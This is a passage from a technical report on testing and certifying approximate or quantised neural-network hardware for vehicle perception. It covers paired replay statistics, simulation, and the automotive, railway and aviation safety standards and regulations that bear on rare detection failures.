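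For quantisation and approximate multipliers, one run on one chip is enough. Undervolting errors differ between chips, so engineers would have to test many chips, including slow and aged ones, over the full range of temperatures.

### Replaying recorded drives

Manufacturers commonly test new software by feeding it sensor data from earlier drives. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace a new road test after a software change if the manufacturer has validated the replay. It can't replace a road test after a sensor change, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different images. A new accelerator is also a hardware change, but it receives the same images as the old one, so the recordings should remain usable. They must contain the raw sensor data, not just the old network's detections.

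In a paired replay, engineers run each recording on both the exact and the approximate hardware and compare the results. Suppose they replay 100,000 encounters and count how often the tracker loses a road user.

| | Approximate hardware keeps the road user | Approximate hardware loses the road user |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hardware keeps the road user | 99,865 | 15 |
| Exact hardware loses the road user | 5 | 115 |

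The exact hardware loses 120 road users and the approximate hardware loses 130. If these numbers came from two separate road tests, the difference of 10 would mean little, because its standard deviation would be about √(120 + 130) ≈ 16. In the paired test, both versions lose the same 115 road users, so these cancel out. Another 20 are lost by only one version, and in 15 of these cases it is the approximate one. If the approximation made no difference overall, a result at least this unfavourable would occur only 2% of the time. Separate road tests would need about 12 times as many encounters to measure the difference as precisely.

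Paired replay also reduces labelling. Software can find the frames in which the two versions disagree, and people then have to check only those. This measures the errors the approximation introduces, but it does not reveal objects that both versions miss.

Replay still requires a large amount of driving. To show that an approximation adds at most one severe miss per two million hours, engineers would need six million hours of recordings in which it adds none, which is nearly 700 years of continuous driving.

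Testers could learn more from fewer recordings by looking at near misses. Detection gaps of five or seven frames are much more common than gaps of 14, and extreme value analysis uses the frequency of the shorter gaps to estimate the frequency of the longer ones. Betschinske and colleagues report that studies of this kind used much less driving than the rule of three requires and still predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, but that the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured danger. The extrapolation would also fail if long gaps had a different cause from short ones. For example, occasional half-second losses of an ordinary car provide no information about a vehicle the detector can't recognise at all.

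### When the car would have acted differently

A recording shows what happened when the original car was driving. Suppose that car detected a stopped lorry and began to brake, and that the approximate version detects the lorry half a second later. At 50 km/h, a car running the approximate version would by then be up to seven metres further along the road than the original. But the next recorded image comes from the original car, which is already slowing down, so from this point on the replay no longer shows what the approximate version would have seen.

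The error can go in either direction. The lorry would look larger from the real position and might be easier to detect, but the car would have less room to stop. False detections cause a similar problem. If the approximate version makes the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, the driver behind the car in the recording doesn't react, so the replay can't show whether there would have been a collision.

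Engineers can therefore trust a replay only until the two versions would have steered or braked noticeably differently. If that never happens, the approximation made no practical difference in that recording. For the other recordings, engineers need a test in which the car's actions affect what it sees next.

### Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests

A simulator can continue the scene from the moment the two versions diverge. It moves the car according to the planner's commands, generates new sensor data from the new position and lets the other road users react. It also makes testing over large distances practical. Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation but only 20 million on the road.

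Simulators can also recreate known crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Running such scenes on exact and approximate hardware would be a cheap way to compare the two in dangerous situations. But people found these situations difficult, and an approximate network might fail in one that a human driver would find easy.

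The main weakness of simulation is its limited realism, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small inaccuracies in a simulator can change the outcome significantly. Comparing two versions of a network in the same simulator cancels some of these inaccuracies, but not all. For example, real glare can push a network's activations outside their 8-bit range, so a simulator that omits it will make quantisation look safer than it is.

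In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real vehicle computer to a simulator, which sends it artificial sensor signals and carries out its commands. Unlike an ordinary simulation, the test includes the chip's actual delays, heat and timing errors. The test has to run in real time, so six million hours of testing would take 250 days on 1,000 test benches running continuously.

A better use of the benches is to test specific scenarios and multiply the failure rate in each by how often that scenario occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the manufacturer wants at most one failure of this kind in ten million hours. The car may then fail in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure are enough, and at one minute each they take 500 hours instead of 30 million.

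This calculation holds only if the simulated encounters vary in the same way as real ones. Engineers can't list every scenario, and they usually test the ones they do list at selected distances and speeds, assuming that the car behaves similarly in between. But a car that stops for a pedestrian at 20 and 25 metres may still miss one at 22 metres if rounding pushes the network's confidence just below the threshold.

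Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. After a change in arithmetic, a manufacturer could use a limited road test to check whether the car's delays and gaps in detection match those predicted by replay and simulation. If they don't match, the manufacturer would have to find out why before relying on any of the simulated hours.

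## How do road-vehicle standards treat rare perception failures?

Road-vehicle standards contain numerical targets for random hardware faults but no limit on how often a working detector may miss a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to set that limit and justify it in a safety case. Approximate hardware is hard to classify under these standards because it can make perception worse even when it works as designed.

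### ISO 26262: faults in the electronics

ISO 26262 applies to malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken memory cell or a software bug. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (S1 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to prevent the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Level D has the strictest requirements.

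*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of levels, in which the sum of the three numbers determines the level. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, the standard requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a fault stops a robotaxi's detector from reporting pedestrians in a city. The injuries could be fatal (3), pedestrians are almost always nearby (4) and there is no driver to step in (3), so the level is D. On a motorway, where pedestrians are very rare (1), the same fault would reach only level A.

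For level D, ISO 26262 gives three targets for random hardware faults:

- Such faults should violate a given safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 100 million hours.
- At least 99% of the hardware's failure rate should come from faults that can't violate the goal on their own, for example because a safety mechanism catches them.
- At least 90% of the remaining failure rate should come from faults that don't stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous.

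Meeting the 99% coverage target doesn't always meet the hourly failure target. If the relevant hardware has 500 faults per billion hours, 99% coverage leaves five dangerous faults, which is within the limit of ten. With 2,000 faults, it leaves 20, so engineers need at least 99.5% coverage.

The hourly target is 500 times stricter than the limit on severe misses that Oboril and colleagues derived for the motorway. At the target rate, a million cars that each drove for an hour a day would have fewer than four violations a year. By the rule of three, confirming that rate in a road test would take 300 million hours without a violation, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components. They have no comparable list of failure rates for neural networks.

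### ISO 21448: systems that work as designed

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, the shortcomings of a system that has no fault. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. A pedestrian in dark clothes could be a triggering condition for a detector with weak contrast in low light. Engineers aim to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

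The manufacturer decides what risk is acceptable. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it can use principles such as a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes, or GAMAB, the French railway principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the old one. The manufacturer then turns the chosen principle into measurable test targets.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a hazard can be minor under ISO 26262 and still need attention under ISO 21448. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so ordinary quality management is enough under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, engineers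 still have to assess the remaining risk despite the low exposure rating, because people could be injured and can't always prevent it.

The example also shows how a percentage can easily understate the requirement. The system has to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it would make 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.

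Even the stricter limit, one false classification in ten hours, is not enough by itself to meet the paper's illustrative risk target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that limit allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, so the car meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600: arguments instead of limits

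ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies the approach of ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and that of ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. According to ISO, it covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, so an error should fall within its scope whether it comes from the network or the chip.

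ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, doesn't specify how good a detector must be. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. It instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

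UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including perception and machine learning, but sets no pass mark for them. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can disprove a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the tracker loses a nearby pedestrian at most once in 1,000 hours. If fleet data show a higher rate, the claim is false and the manufacturer must revise the safety case or the car.

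### A limit on missed stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, derives requirements for a detector of stop signs. The derivation has four steps:

1. The safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet, which gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign.
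3. They work out how many frames the car needs to recognise a sign and how far away it must do so. The resulting requirement is that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
4. They translate this, together with limits on false detections and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

The example gives no numbers for the first two steps, so readers can't check whether 95% follows from them. If the car is allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 200 signs in that distance, it can miss 0.5% of them.

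At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in six seconds, which is 60 frames at ten frames a second. The 200 signs appear in 12,000 frames (ignoring the extra ones while the car brakes), and the detector may miss the sign in 600 of them. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Missed frames | Share of frames with a detection | Signs missed completely per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| The first three frames of every approach | 95% | 0 |
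| Three scattered frames in every approach | 95% | 0 |
| All 60 frames for ten signs, none for the others | 95% | 10 |

A detector that completely misses one sign in twenty therefore meets the requirement, although its miss rate is ten times the assumed limit. Faded signs or signs half hidden by a hedge could easily produce this pattern. The stopped-car safety case by Salay and colleagues at least counts misses within one encounter, but it assumes they are independent.

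Applying the 95% requirement to each sign separately would rule out the third detector, but it would also reject harmless detectors. A detector that had an independent 5% chance of missing each frame would miss more than three frames for about 35% of signs, even though the tracker could bridge almost all of these gaps.

Whether 80 metres is enough also depends on the car's speed. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, a car needs about 37 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. It could miss a sign for the first three seconds after coming within 80 metres and still stop comfortably. At 60 miles per hour it would need about 133 metres, so detecting the sign at 80 metres would be too late. Hawkins notes that the distance depends on the maximum speed and the worst braking conditions, but the example states neither.

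A requirement closer to the original limit would have the car confirm at least 99.5% of stop signs before it has to start braking. By the rule of three, 600 different signs without a failure would support this claim. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a car could collect them in 3,000 miles.

### From 95% of frames to a score of 0.90

The final step doesn't preserve the 95%. A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the machine-learning requirement but finds signs in only 90% of frames. If another detector finds 96 of 100 signs but one in ten of its reports is false at every confidence level, its average precision is about 0.86, and it fails the requirement even though it finds enough signs.

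Average precision doesn't depend on the confidence threshold, so a detector could score 0.95 and still miss many signs if engineers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of such frames must be free of false detections, which at 10 frames per second would still allow six frames with false detections a minute. It could also forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99%, in which case a detector that reported a stop sign in every frame with 98% confidence would pass.

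Mean average precision is also supposed to ensure that the car places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. With a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide would appear about 19 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the predicted box were one pixel too small in both width and height, it would still overlap the true box by about 90%, but software that estimated distance from the size of the box would place the sign about 4.5 metres too far away.

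Hawkins proposes justifying the score by showing that a box with too little overlap also violates the distance limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box that violates the distance limit has too little overlap. Otherwise, a detector can pass the overlap test despite dangerous position errors.

The detector must also reach 0.90 in various conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, although some are unrealistic. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of less than one image per type of sign in each combination. Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images.

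In a test with artificial haze, the selected model scored above 0.90 at haze levels up to half the maximum. Hawkins suggests that the manufacturer could respond to such a result by limiting the fog in which the car may drive. That would be a sensible use of the test, and the example is meant to show one round of a process that engineers would repeat many times. But without the limit on missed signs, another round could improve the score and leave the same gap.

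### Where deliberate approximation belongs

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". An approximate multiplier designed to return 4,000 for 100 × 45 is therefore not malfunctioning when it does so. If this error makes the network miss a pedestrian, the miss is a functional insufficiency, a category for which the regulation gives missed detections as an example.

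The definitions don't mention deliberate approximation, so the following classification is an interpretation.

| Error | Behaviour | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, or an approximate multiplier within its specification | The same error for the same input | Functional insufficiency |
| A wrongly chosen scale, or a multiplier that exceeds its specified error | The same error for the same input, contrary to the specification | Systematic fault |
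| A timing error at low voltage | Varies with the chip, the temperature and the previous calculation | Between a systematic and a random hardware fault |
| A bit flipped by radiation | Unpredictable | Random hardware fault |

Treating fixed arithmetic errors as insufficiencies is difficult in practice because ISO 21448 describes triggering conditions as features of the scene, such as glare, while a multiplier's error depends on the numbers inside the network. Engineers would have to find out which scenes produce the numbers that cause errors. For the multiplier that drops three rows, one such scene might be a dark figure on a dark road.

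Undervolting errors are systematic in that they result from a decision to lower the voltage, and engineers can remove them by raising it. They still resemble random hardware faults because no one can predict an individual error. The usual failure rates for chips assume operation within the maker's voltage limits, so engineers can't use them to estimate how often undervolting causes timing errors.

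If undervolting errors counted against the level D target, very few of them could be allowed to violate the safety goal. If one multiply-accumulate in 10¹⁵ is wrong, a network that performs 86 billion multiply-accumulates per image, at 30 images a second, would make about nine errors an hour. To meet the target of 10⁻⁸ violations per hour, at most one in 930 million of these errors could violate the safety goal. Most errors in a neural network are harmless, but showing that so few are harmful would be extremely difficult.

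The usual safety mechanisms also work poorly on approximate hardware. A common way to detect random faults is to run the same calculation on two identical circuits and compare the results. Two identical approximate multipliers produce the same wrong product, so the comparison does not reveal the error. With undervolted circuits, the two results may differ so often that the alarm becomes useless.

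The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, advises manufacturers to assess hardware failures and functional insufficiencies separately because they differ in nature and thresholds. It describes the methods for hardware failures as well established. For functional insufficiencies, it recommends combining numerical results with qualitative arguments. With separate assessments, both teams could overlook errors caused by approximation if the hardware team treats them as intended behaviour and the perception team tests only the exact baseline.

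### The gap between development and the car

Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, and to evaluate their effect on the safety requirements. Training a network in 32-bit arithmetic in a data centre and running it in 8-bit arithmetic in a car is clearly such a difference. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a manufacturer must re-approve any modified AI system before returning it to service, which presumably applies to a change of arithmetic.

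The BSI example never discusses fixed multiplier errors. It assumes that other work deals with random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform. A fixed multiplier error is neither, so it isn't formally excluded. Hawkins compares the cameras used for training and for driving, but not the number formats or the chips.

The omission could determine whether the detector passes. The example uses a YOLO detector, and the smaller YOLO network that Karjol and Hanna tested lost 6% of its score when they converted it to 8 bits. With the same relative loss, a stop-sign detector that scored 0.92 on the developers' computers would drop to about 0.86 and fail the 0.90 requirement. It is unclear whether any published guidance or safety case covers a deliberately approximated perception network in detail.

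### The UN regulations of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two texts that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Two were needed because countries belong to different agreements. The UN regulation is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The global technical regulation is also open to countries with other systems, such as the United States.

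Both texts rely mainly on a safety case and a safety management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks from design to operation. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts depend more on these two elements and on in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a report of the March meeting reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

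Manufacturers must show that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the evidence. Under draft guidance reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison, and no single approach has priority. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may demand audits, further tests, or evidence that a simulator is realistic enough. These descriptions suggest that reviewers assess the manufacturer's safety argument rather than apply a fixed limit on missed detections.

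Draft UN Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

### A death rate and a braking time in EU law

Under the European Commission regulation, in place since 2022, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful drivers. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. The Commission's Joint Research Centre stresses that this is an example and that manufacturers may use another measure, such as the injury or collision rate.

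The EU value of one death in ten million hours is stricter than the 2013 US average for human drivers, which was about 2.7 deaths in ten million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. If one in ten severe accidents were fatal, the EU value would correspond to one severe accident per million hours, the lower target of Oboril and colleagues. The EU value covers the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer still has to work out how many missed detections it allows.

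The regulation also requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, as in the parked-van example, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

For road users who cut into the car's lane, there is a minimum time to collision above which the car must avoid a crash. The values in the regulation match the formula

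t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ the 0.1 seconds the car has to begin emergency braking, and τ the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, t is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

This sets an indirect limit on detection gaps. At ten frames a second, the car has about seven frames before the road user cuts in and one afterwards. If the detector misses the road user in all eight, the car brakes too late. In a borderline case at 60 km/h, starting to brake 0.1 seconds late leads to a collision at about 16 km/h. Under the regulation, the limit applies in all weather. An approximation that prolongs detection gaps could make them exceed it.

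Passing a scenario test provides little evidence that failures are rare. If a car avoids the collision in all ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%. The scenario tests therefore check that the car can perform the manoeuvre, and the safety case has to provide the evidence that it rarely fails.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h and was a step towards allowing sales without the previous cap of 1,500 vehicles per type per year. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

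The definition depends on what the detector can do, so a manufacturer whose approximation made small children harder to detect could try to declare a larger object. The authority would have to prevent this. The 2022 rules support a strict reading because they call for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

### Rules in the UK, China and the United States

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no maximum rate of missed detections. In 2025, the government announced that it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The UN regulation uses almost the same comparison with a human driver, as Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* explains, so a manufacturer may be able to use much of the same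 evidence for both the Act and the regulation.

China has gone further in making the global rules binding nationally. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers cars that drive themselves with a person ready to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no such person within their operational design domain (Level 4). According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the Chinese ministry had said the national standard would contain more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation. It is unclear whether these include a numerical limit for perception.

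In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of applying for type approval. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft regulation, including possible conflicts with those standards, in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). After the UN vote in June, the US government is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, but it can decline if it explains why in writing. The vote therefore doesn't by itself oblige a US manufacturer to submit a safety case.

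## How do railways and aviation handle the same problem?

Railway and aviation engineers start from a tolerable failure rate for each hazard and divide it among the parts of the system. For the worst hazards, this rate is about one failure in a billion hours. Neither industry has an established way to show that a neural network meets such a rate, and European aviation guidance currently keeps networks out of the most critical functions.

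### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation figure comes from accident statistics. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gives each an equal share:

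10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 is an admittedly arbitrary assumption. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Less severe failure conditions have looser limits, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, defines four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the highest, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures of a function is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. EU Regulation 402/2013 on railway risk assessment, as amended in 2015, uses a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths, and 10⁻⁷ for one that would typically affect very few people but kill at least one.

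The limit that Oboril and colleagues derived for severe misses on the motorway, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is 5,000 times looser than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because most severe misses don't lead to a crash, whereas a catastrophic failure in an aeroplane usually kills many people.

### Dividing the rate in a fault tree

A fault tree starts with a hazard and works back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the hazard, engineers add their rates. If several causes must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

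Suppose a driverless train has a camera channel and a lidar channel, either of which can trigger the brakes. The train may lose its ability to brake for obstacles at most once in a billion hours, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each channel breaks down once in 100,000 hours, and an hourly self-test finds a broken channel and stops the train. The probability that both channels break down independently in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can divide the remaining 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ between the other two causes.

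| Cause | Permitted rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Both channels break down independently in the same hour | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One event disables both channels | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The brake controller fails | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | 10⁻⁹ |

If the self-test ran only once a day, the first rate would rise to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ and exceed the total limit by itself. The second row is the hardest to satisfy, because at most one in 20,000 channel breakdowns is allowed to disable the other channel too. A shared power supply could easily cause more than that, as could a shared accelerator running at too low a voltage.

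Missed detections fit poorly into such a tree. A detector that misses a person in dark clothes passes every self-test and may work correctly a minute later. Engineers would need the probability of a miss per encounter and the probability that the second sensor misses the same person.

### Why software has no failure rate

Hardware components wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails whenever an input triggers an error in it, and two copies of the same program fail together. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) that conventional assessments therefore treat only hardware as subject to random failure. These assessments don't quantify software reliability, and they treat development errors as a possible common cause of several failures.

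Testing can't practically confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since it would take billions of hours. Railways and aviation instead require more rigorous development for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. In aviation, for example, tests of level C software must execute every statement. For level A, the strictest, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

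The whole system's low failure rate comes from its architecture. A railway signalling system can compare the results of two computers and stop the trains if they differ. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it carries several computers, sometimes with software written by different teams.

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because nearly the same multiplications and additions run for every image, so a single test image may execute almost every line. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, points out that engineers can't trace trained weights back to requirements the way they can with ordinary source code.

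### Cameras and lidar on driverless trains

Driverless metros have run for decades with little need for learned perception. Signalling keeps the trains apart, and fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track. Regional lines have level crossings and long unfenced stretches, so a train without a driver would have to detect people, cars and fallen trees itself.

The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens and started in 2022, worked on a safety argument for this kind of obstacle detection on regional trains. It combined methods for testing neural networks with the evidence that railway approval requires. The project did not itself approve such a system for regular service.

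The right limit for such a detector is less obvious than for signalling. A train driver can't always see an obstacle early enough to stop, so a detector could improve on human drivers without coming near 10⁻⁹. The driver's performance would be a natural baseline under the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the old one. It is unclear whether any railway authority has set a numerical limit for a perception network.

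In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied conformal prediction to railway signals in images taken from the train driver's viewpoint. They enlarged the detector's boxes so that they would cover the signals at a chosen rate. The guarantee has the same limits as on the road. If a train passes 20 signals an hour and 1% of the boxes fail to cover their signal, there is one failure every five hours, which is 200 million times the signalling rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

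One advantage of railways is that signals stand at known positions, so a train with an accurate map can detect that it has missed one and slow down. The map doesn't help the train detect people on the track.

### Which networks may fly?

EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components that contain no items at assurance levels A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures, because experience is limited and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet. It also forbids lowering the assurance level of individual items within such a component. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 also sets level C as the highest level for aircraft. The draft covers only supervised learning before deployment, so the network can't keep learning in flight. For ground-based air traffic control software, it allows one level that EASA's paper excludes.

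Level C corresponds to major failures, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, twice Oboril and colleagues' limit for severe misses. A failure that could kill even a few passengers counts as at least hazardous. By the same criteria, a driverless car's pedestrian detector would probably need level B or higher, and EASA wouldn't currently accept a neural network for it.

Daedalean's Visual Landing System, one of EASA's examples, shows what the current limits allow. It uses a forward-looking camera to find hard-surface runways and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. It is for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility, so the pilot can also see the runway, and the system only provides information. A missed runway would be inconvenient, but a wrong position could mislead the pilot, so the system also reports how uncertain its outputs are and whether they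 are valid.

The applicant chooses the metrics and acceptable levels for such a network's particular use and has to justify them in the safety assessment. EASA doesn't prescribe a detection rate. A second example, developed with Boeing, is closer to driving because its cameras detect the centreline and obstacles while an aircraft taxis.

Aviation rules are still developing. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) already requires applicants with neural networks in small aeroplanes to meet the objectives in the first issue of the Concept Paper. According to EASA's status report (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper in June 2026. This draft adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

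The November proposal is a general framework. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

The first SAE ballot on ED-324/ARP6983 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but an annual report published that month (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, as late as June 2027.

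### Turning a test score into a failure probability

For neural networks, EASA departs from the practice of giving software no failure probability. If the safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant has to estimate them conservatively from the network's measured performance. EASA outlines one way to do this:

1. Engineers list the ways in which the network can fail and choose metrics that reflect them.
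2. They translate the measured error into a failure probability, with a margin for data the network hasn't seen.
3. They work out how later processing, such as tracking, changes that probability.
4. They look for conditions in which the error is unusually high and add safeguards or restrict the system's use.

EASA warns that the estimated errors are averages and acknowledges that connecting them to safety analysis remains difficult. The fourth step partly addresses this problem because it could reveal that a detector with a good average fails at night, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a long run of misses in ordinary conditions.

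The margin in the second step can be very large. One formula in the Concept Paper limits the gap between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation:

gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of network can fit. The smaller driving detector that Karjol and Hanna quantised has 11.2 million weights. If d equals that number, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point would take about 1.4 trillion independent training images.

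EASA concludes that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test images give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the network's size. This method is practical, but the margin is still far from the failure rates of critical aircraft systems.

The committee behind ED-324 describes a deployed network differently, as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But its presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means the network meets its threshold and the rest of the system can handle the remaining errors.

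### From the trained model to the embedded model

Under aviation guidance, engineers verify a network twice, first after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) depicts this as a W-shaped process. In the usual V shape, engineers move down from requirements to implementation and back up through testing. The W adds a second V so that the trained model and the embedded "inference model" each have their own checks.

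EASA says that quantisation and pruning can affect a network's behaviour, and the applicant must document them and assess their effect. The guidance also allows engineers to make optimisations during implementation, such as using fixed-point arithmetic, but only if the network's behaviour stays the same within agreed tolerances. Otherwise, the change goes back to the learning stage and is included in the verification there.

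Conversion to 8 bits could therefore fall on either side of this line. Karjol and Hanna's detectors, which lost 6% and 23% of their scores, would almost certainly have to return to an earlier stage of development. The same should apply to an approximate multiplier that noticeably changes the output, although this is an interpretation of the guidance.

To show that the embedded model is equivalent to the trained one, the applicant has to provide several kinds of evidence:

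- Tolerances, set in advance, for the difference between the outputs of the two models.
- A check that conversion has preserved the required properties. EASA expects this to need specific verification methods and gives formal methods as an example.
- An analysis of differences between the training and target computers, including their mathematical libraries, unless all verification takes place on the target.
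- A new run on the test set, with an explanation of any difference in performance.
- New tests with sensor noise, bad weather and unusual inputs.
- Tests on the target computer, both alone and connected to the real sensors or representative interfaces.

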